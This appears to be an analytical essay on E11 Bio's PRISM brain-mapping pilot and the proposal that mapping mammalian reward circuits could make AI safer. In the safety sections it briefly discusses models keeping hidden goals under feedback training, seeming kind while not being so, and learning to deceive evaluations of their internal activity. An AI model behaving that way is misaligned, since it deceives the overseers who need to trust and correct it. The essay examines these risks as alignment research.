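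In the preprint's abstract, the researchers describe PRISM reconnecting neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, but they only simulated the larger gaps, and in the main text they call this a direction for future research. On Sciety, a site that collects comments on new papers, a reviewer praised the method but could not find any real reconnections over such distances. A comment on the same page says that accuracy seems to level off between 12 and 18 bits. If so, adding more bits may not help much until the team fixes some other source of error.

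The synapse data are among the pilot's stronger results. The software found about nine million likely excitatory synapses, at a density that agrees with earlier electron microscopy. The team also examined 247 thorny excrescences, which are large, complex synaptic structures, on the dendrites of six cells. Those close together on a dendrite tended to be similar in size, which the team reports as a new finding. The correlation was 0.37, so the size of neighbouring excrescences accounts for only about 14% of the variation in size.

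These results are not a connectome. A wiring diagram must include the cells on both sides of each synapse, but PRISM traces only neurons labelled by the virus, about half of the cell bodies in this volume. Many axons in a block this small also come from cells outside it, so the pilot could not map a complete circuit. E11 Bio plans to combine barcodes with a stain that shows the outlines of all cells, as in LICONN, another expansion microscopy method.

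### The promise of a mouse connectome by 2029

In December 2024, Payne predicted that a mouse connectome could be possible within five years. E11 Bio would aim to increase both its imaging volume and its number of barcodes about tenfold each year. The pilot covers 0.01 cubic millimetres and a mouse brain is about 500, so the volume has to grow 50,000-fold. At tenfold growth a year, this would take 4.7 years, until about August 2029, only a few months before the five years end.

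It would have required a dataset of about 0.1 cubic millimetres by December 2025 and a full cubic millimetre by December 2026. E11 Bio does not appear to have released either. The preprint, due in early 2025, came out that September and described the same 18-bit pilot that Payne had previewed in the roadmap.

E11 Bio released Volara, software for processing large image volumes, in May 2025 and made the pilot's images and segmentations public that October. Its *Latest Blog* page still had nothing newer in late May 2026. In August 2026, its *PRISM Technology* page offered only the pilot's data and tools, and the Synthetic Neurobiology Group's website still listed the paper by Park and colleagues as a preprint.

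E11 Bio may have larger datasets that it has not published. It has advertised for a scientist to develop faster imaging with "molecular barcodes", so it may also be changing its method. But the publicly reported volume has not grown in two years. If it is still 0.01 cubic millimetres, it would have to grow about 37-fold a year to reach a whole mouse brain by December 2029. At the planned tenfold rate, E11 Bio would get there in about August 2031. That would still be earlier than the goal Wellcome proposed in 2023, a whole mouse connectome in 10 to 15 years.

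### Other ways to map a brain

Electron microscopy remains the established method, and its users are expanding their work too. A map of a male fly's central nervous system required seven electron microscopes running for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for an earlier fly connectome, is trying to bring the technology to more biologists.

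Other groups use barcodes to avoid tracing altogether. *Synaptic MEMOIR* describes protein barcodes that travel to a neuron's synapses, so researchers can use a microscope to match them to the cell body without following the branch between them. It maps the projections of 113 fly neurons in 9.5 million cubic micrometres, almost the same volume as the PRISM pilot. *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain* (Touchstone, 2026) reports that a University of Illinois team used RNA barcodes to map connections among thousands of neurons in the mouse brain. Matching barcodes can show which cells connect without the tracing errors that PRISM tries to correct, but unlike PRISM, it does not record each neuron's full shape.

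## The argument that brain maps could make AI safer

AI safety is a small part of Payne's public work. He presents brain maps mainly as a tool for neuroscience and medicine. Of the recorded talks on his Foresight Institute page, only the one from May 2024 has AI safety in its title. But he and Marblestone have used the AI safety argument to ask the US government for $150 million.

### How the argument developed

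According to a one-paragraph summary in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), Payne argued in the 2024 talk that the human brain, which neuroscientists already study, is a general intelligence aligned with human values. He argued that their expertise could speed up work on aligning AI, and suggested that connectomics could produce results within a decade.

That November, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the main ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Payne and Marblestone are two of its 15 authors, so the review is not independent support for their views. In his December 2024 roadmap, Payne cited it for the claim that a mouse connectome could improve AI safety. In the same bullet point, he first listed a different benefit, more powerful AI that can keep learning and uses less energy.

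The fullest version of the argument is *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which Marblestone and Payne wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. E11 Bio dates it to 11 August 2025. When Payne and colleagues announced the full PRISM results that October, they mentioned safer AI only in passing, alongside curing brain disorders and simulating the brain.

Payne has therefore said little about AI safety in his own name. The detailed case appears only in work he co-signed, and it is unclear who contributed which ideas. But his talk covered the circuits behind social instincts more than a year before the essay, so he already held that part of the view.

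### Three routes from a brain map to safer AI

Payne's talk covered three ways brain maps could make AI safer. One is to study the brain circuits that encode social instincts and control learning, then build AI with similar mechanisms.

Brain maps could also help with whole brain emulation. A simulated brain has an enormous number of unknown values, and a connectome removes many of them. For example, 1,000 neurons have almost a million possible one-way connections between them. If a map showed that only 10,000 of these exist, a modeller would have to estimate 10,000 connection strengths instead of almost a million.

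Proponents hope that a faithful copy of a human mind would keep human values. Mineault and colleagues note that this approach has been unappealing as a plan for the next seven years or so because it is hard to map a human brain and measure how its neurons behave, but they think new microscopes may justify another look. A reader reviewing *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a blog post about existential risk from AI, suggests that an AI could also study such a copy to infer what people value.

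The post itself, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), is more cautious about emulation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build a new brain-like AI, and that someone would probably do that first. Having human connectomes ready in advance might narrow the gap between the two. But if researchers still misunderstood the circuits behind social instincts, they might produce an emulation with human intelligence but without the drives that make a person safe.

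The last route is brain-computer interfaces, which Payne said could keep humans involved in exploring ways to align AI. His roadmap also mentions them, but as a medical benefit. Rao calls them an expensive, slow and high-risk route to alignment. At the same workshop, Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned that people might still be at risk from AI even if their brains were directly connected to it.

### The case for mapping reward circuits

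The joint essay concentrates on the circuits behind social behaviour. Its argument has four premises:

1. Reward signals shape how AI systems behave, and can push them towards harmful behaviour.
2. Mammals have several layers of reward circuits deep in the brain, whose competing signals keep impulses in check and favour bonding, parenting and play.
3. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.
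4. A map of these circuits could help developers design rewards that make AI systems cooperative.

Marblestone and Payne contrast this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. They worry that this training changes a model's behaviour but not its hidden goals, so the model resembles a sociopath who has learned to seem kind.

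The third premise is the best supported, because the large mammalian maps made so far cover only pieces of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and leave out the deeper structures. There is also good evidence that brains learn from something like the rewards used in AI. Neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, which matches the error signal in a standard family of learning algorithms.

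However, the brain's rewards are more complicated than those in a typical AI system. Mineault and colleagues describe separate drives for food, water, sleep, affection and social recognition, among others. Many of these rewards weaken once an animal has had enough, and they change over its lifetime.

Animals can also learn new things to want. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own attempts with that memory. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Cortical areas make this comparison and send the result to reward circuits that evolved much earlier. A connectome could show which parts of a mammal's cortex send signals to its dopamine neurons, and so where learned rewards might originate. Researchers have already traced some reward pathways this way in flies, and have traced connections in areas of the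 mouse brain that regulate social needs.

Byrnes offers the strongest support from outside E11 Bio, although he thanked Marblestone for comments on a draft. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies inborn drives. He estimates the learning subsystem makes up 96% of the brain. In his view, human morality and friendship ultimately depend on the steering subsystem, which contains hundreds of specialised circuits that few researchers have studied. He therefore expects cheap connectomes to be especially useful for studying it.

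### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

Marblestone and Payne propose a new focused research organization, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative (CBCI), to be funded through the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It would cost $150 million over five years, with about $50 million for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million for operating expenses such as staff, supplies and computing. Both disclose an interest in the plan. CBCI would use techniques from Payne's organization and follow the model that Marblestone's promotes.

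CBCI would map five brains from four species with contrasting social behaviour. A male and a female laboratory mouse would serve as the baseline. The other three brains would come from the prairie vole, which forms monogamous bonds; the tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates; and the naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies and may have evolved a different solution to the problem of designing rewards. Comparing species should also keep researchers from overinterpreting the quirks of one animal.

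In its first year, the organisation would set up its equipment and release images of a ten-cubic-millimetre pilot volume. It would finish the male mouse by the end of the second year, label the reward circuits in the third and add the three other species in the fourth. In the fifth, it would complete the datasets and open the facility to outside users. The schedule does not include a completion date for the female mouse.

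The pilot would cover 1,000 times the volume that E11 Bio has published with PRISM, and the first mouse, a year later, would require another 50-fold increase. This is ambitious. According to *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health, a Harvard project led by Jeff Lichtman has five years, from September 2023 to August 2028, to image ten cubic millimetres as well, using electron microscopes. CBCI would have $30 million a year, compared with the Harvard grant's $3.3 million in 2024, and light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes. But CBCI's budget, like Payne's estimate for a single mouse, depends on software doing nearly all the proofreading.

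There is no public report that Congress or the NSF has funded CBCI. The closest opportunity so far is the NSF's X-Labs programme, a $1.5 billion initiative announced in May 2026 (The Quantum Insider, *NSF Announces $1.5 Billion X-Labs Initiative to Pursue Generational Breakthrough Science Efforts*, 2026). Marblestone and Payne had linked their plan to a proposal of the same name by Caleb Watney in the same essay collection. The NSF programme is due to fund independent teams with set milestones over ten years. It also uses "other transaction" agreements, the flexible contracts that Marblestone and Payne had recommended.

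CBCI would not fit the programme easily. R&D World lists the first two topics as quantum systems and scientific instruments for sensing and imaging. A team could propose better microscopes for connectomics under the imaging topic, but NSF pays each team at most $1.5 million in the first phase, or 1% of CBCI's budget. NSF planned to begin that phase in November 2026 and the next in August 2027. It also wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and build technology that private investors will support, but CBCI would mainly produce free datasets.

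In May 2026, the NIH posted a funding call for technology that can produce wiring diagrams of entire brains (NIH, 2026). The call's stated aim is to treat and cure brain disorders, so the NIH would be supporting the mapping without endorsing the AI safety argument.

### What wiring can reveal about rewards

The fourth premise is the weakest, because designing a reward requires much more than a wiring map. Mineault and colleagues, Payne included, acknowledge that the strength of connections sometimes matters more than their existence. They say information is also missing about learning rules and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, some chemical signals travel outside the synapses, so activity spreads in ways that can't be predicted from the wiring. Nobody knows how serious this problem is in larger animals.

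The best reply comes from research on flies. One team simulated a whole fly brain using very simple model neurons, connected as in the fly connectome, and the simulation reproduced known feeding and grooming behaviours. Wiring can therefore reveal much about inborn behaviour, and Byrnes thinks social instincts are largely inborn too. However, scientists could check the results because they already understood feeding and grooming in flies, and they know far less about the circuits behind affection or parental care in mammals. CBCI would also label neurotransmitters and cell types, which would fill some of the gaps in the wiring diagram.

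Even with more data, it may be hard to tell what a brain circuit's goal is, because different goals can produce similar results. In one experiment, researchers compared artificial networks with the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word matched the brain data no better than one trained to translate German into English. That experiment used brain activity rather than a wiring map, which would help to rule out some explanations. But researchers would still need to record from living animals and observe their behaviour to learn what each circuit rewards. Marblestone and Payne's budget summary doesn't mention recording from animals or observing their behaviour.

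### Whether mammals are a good model

Mammals also fight, defend territory and favour their own group. Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war and prefer people close to them, and that copying the whole brain would copy these faults. They recommend copying only selected features, such as the ability to cooperate and to understand other minds. Mineault makes the same point to neuroscientists in *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, published in The Transmitter, and adds that many of the relevant abilities are still poorly understood.

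Selective copying assumes that the good features can be separated from the bad, which may not be true. A prairie vole's bond with its mate is a form of favouritism, and the circuits that produce it might also produce hostility to outsiders. Comparing species could help test this, but CBCI would map only one brain each from the vole, shrew and mole-rat. Any difference between two of these brains could come from the species' social lives, from some other difference between the species, or from the individual animals. Payne says that understanding the diversity of brains will take many comparisons. Once CBCI had its equipment, it could map more animals at a lower cost per brain.

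None of the five brains would be human, either. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from Wellcome's figures to estimate that a human connectome would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion with electron microscopy. They think barcodes and light microscopes might bring this below $1 billion within ten years, but nobody has yet used those methods on even a whole mouse brain.

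Social instincts might also fail to protect people from a far more capable AI. Humans rarely feel a duty towards microbes, and an AI might come to regard humans similarly. Dogs are a partial counterexample, because they can be friendly to humans and even goats, but they are not vastly more powerful than either.

### From reward circuits to language models

Marblestone and Payne hope that their maps will provide a template for putting social circuits into the most advanced AI models, but they do not explain how to do so. Today's leading systems grew out of language models, which learn first from huge amounts of text and only later from rewards. A mammal learns from rewards throughout its life, and many of those rewards depend on the state of its body. It is not obvious what hunger or the comfort of touch would correspond to in a language model.

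General principles of how brains work may be easier to apply to AI than specific circuits. For example, developers could give an AI several competing rewards, or make each reward weaken once the system has obtained enough of it. But neuroscientists already know that brains work this way, so AI researchers can test these ideas without waiting for a connectome. To justify the cost of the maps on safety grounds, Marblestone and Payne need an example of a useful design that researchers could discover only by mapping the brain's wiring in detail.

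They criticise human feedback because training on rewards can leave hidden goals untouched, but a reward inspired by the brain might have the same flaw. They could reply that the brain's reward circuits respond to more than outward behaviour because they receive signals from inside the animal's cortex, as in songbirds. An AI equivalent would have to judge a model partly by its internal activity, and developers would need to show that the model could not learn to deceive that evaluation as well.

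Byrnes's case has a similar weakness. He assumes future AI will use learning algorithms like those of the cortex, because he expects language models to stop improving before they transform the world. If they do not stop, he thinks transformative AI will arrive too soon for any other research programme to matter. Language models have continued to improve rapidly since he wrote this in 2023, which makes his assumption riskier.

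### Whether the maps would arrive in time

Marblestone and Payne wrote in 2025 that there was still time to develop new approaches, and that they expected AI agents to take on long, complex tasks in the coming years. By late 2026, agents were already completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. If CBCI received its funding at the start of 2027 and kept to its schedule, it would finish the first mouse at the end of 2028 and the other species in 2030. Researchers would then have to interpret the maps, turn the findings into a training method and persuade AI companies to use it.

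The schedule looks optimistic. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a complete connectome, but it was still a fly's. According to Payne, a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's. In a 2023 comment on Byrnes's post, a software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory thought even a decade was somewhat optimistic for a mouse, and expected human-level AI to arrive well before brain emulation.

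Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the future progress in connectomics, including better simulations of neural circuits. Brain maps might therefore arrive sooner, but the same advances would also speed up development of the AI systems that the maps are meant to make safer. The argument is more persuasive for treating the maps as a hedge in case AI progress slows or companies still lack a reliable way to design rewards in the 2030s. The maps would also help medical research whether or not they contribute to AI safety.

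### The risk of speeding up AI

Brain maps could also make AI more capable before they make it safer. Payne presents better AI as a benefit in his roadmap, and he and Marblestone mention energy-efficient computer chips and US leadership among the benefits of CBCI. Anyone could use the open datasets for these purposes.

In the most developed reply, Byrnes compares the connections in an adult cortex to the numbers inside a trained AI model, which record what it has learned but give only indirect clues about how it learned. He therefore expects connectomes to reveal little about the cortex's learning algorithm, which he regards as the dangerous part, and much more about the inborn drives that could make AI safer. He wants researchers to understand the drives first and the cortex much later.

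Payne's hopes conflict with this reply. If a mouse connectome helped engineers build AI that can keep learning, as he suggests in the roadmap, it would provide some of the knowledge that Byrnes wants to delay. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, the maps are safer to publish, but Payne has overstated their value for AI capabilities. A project designed mainly for safety could reduce the risk by first mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem, along with the connections from the cortex to them. CBCI would instead map the whole mouse brain before labelling the reward circuits.
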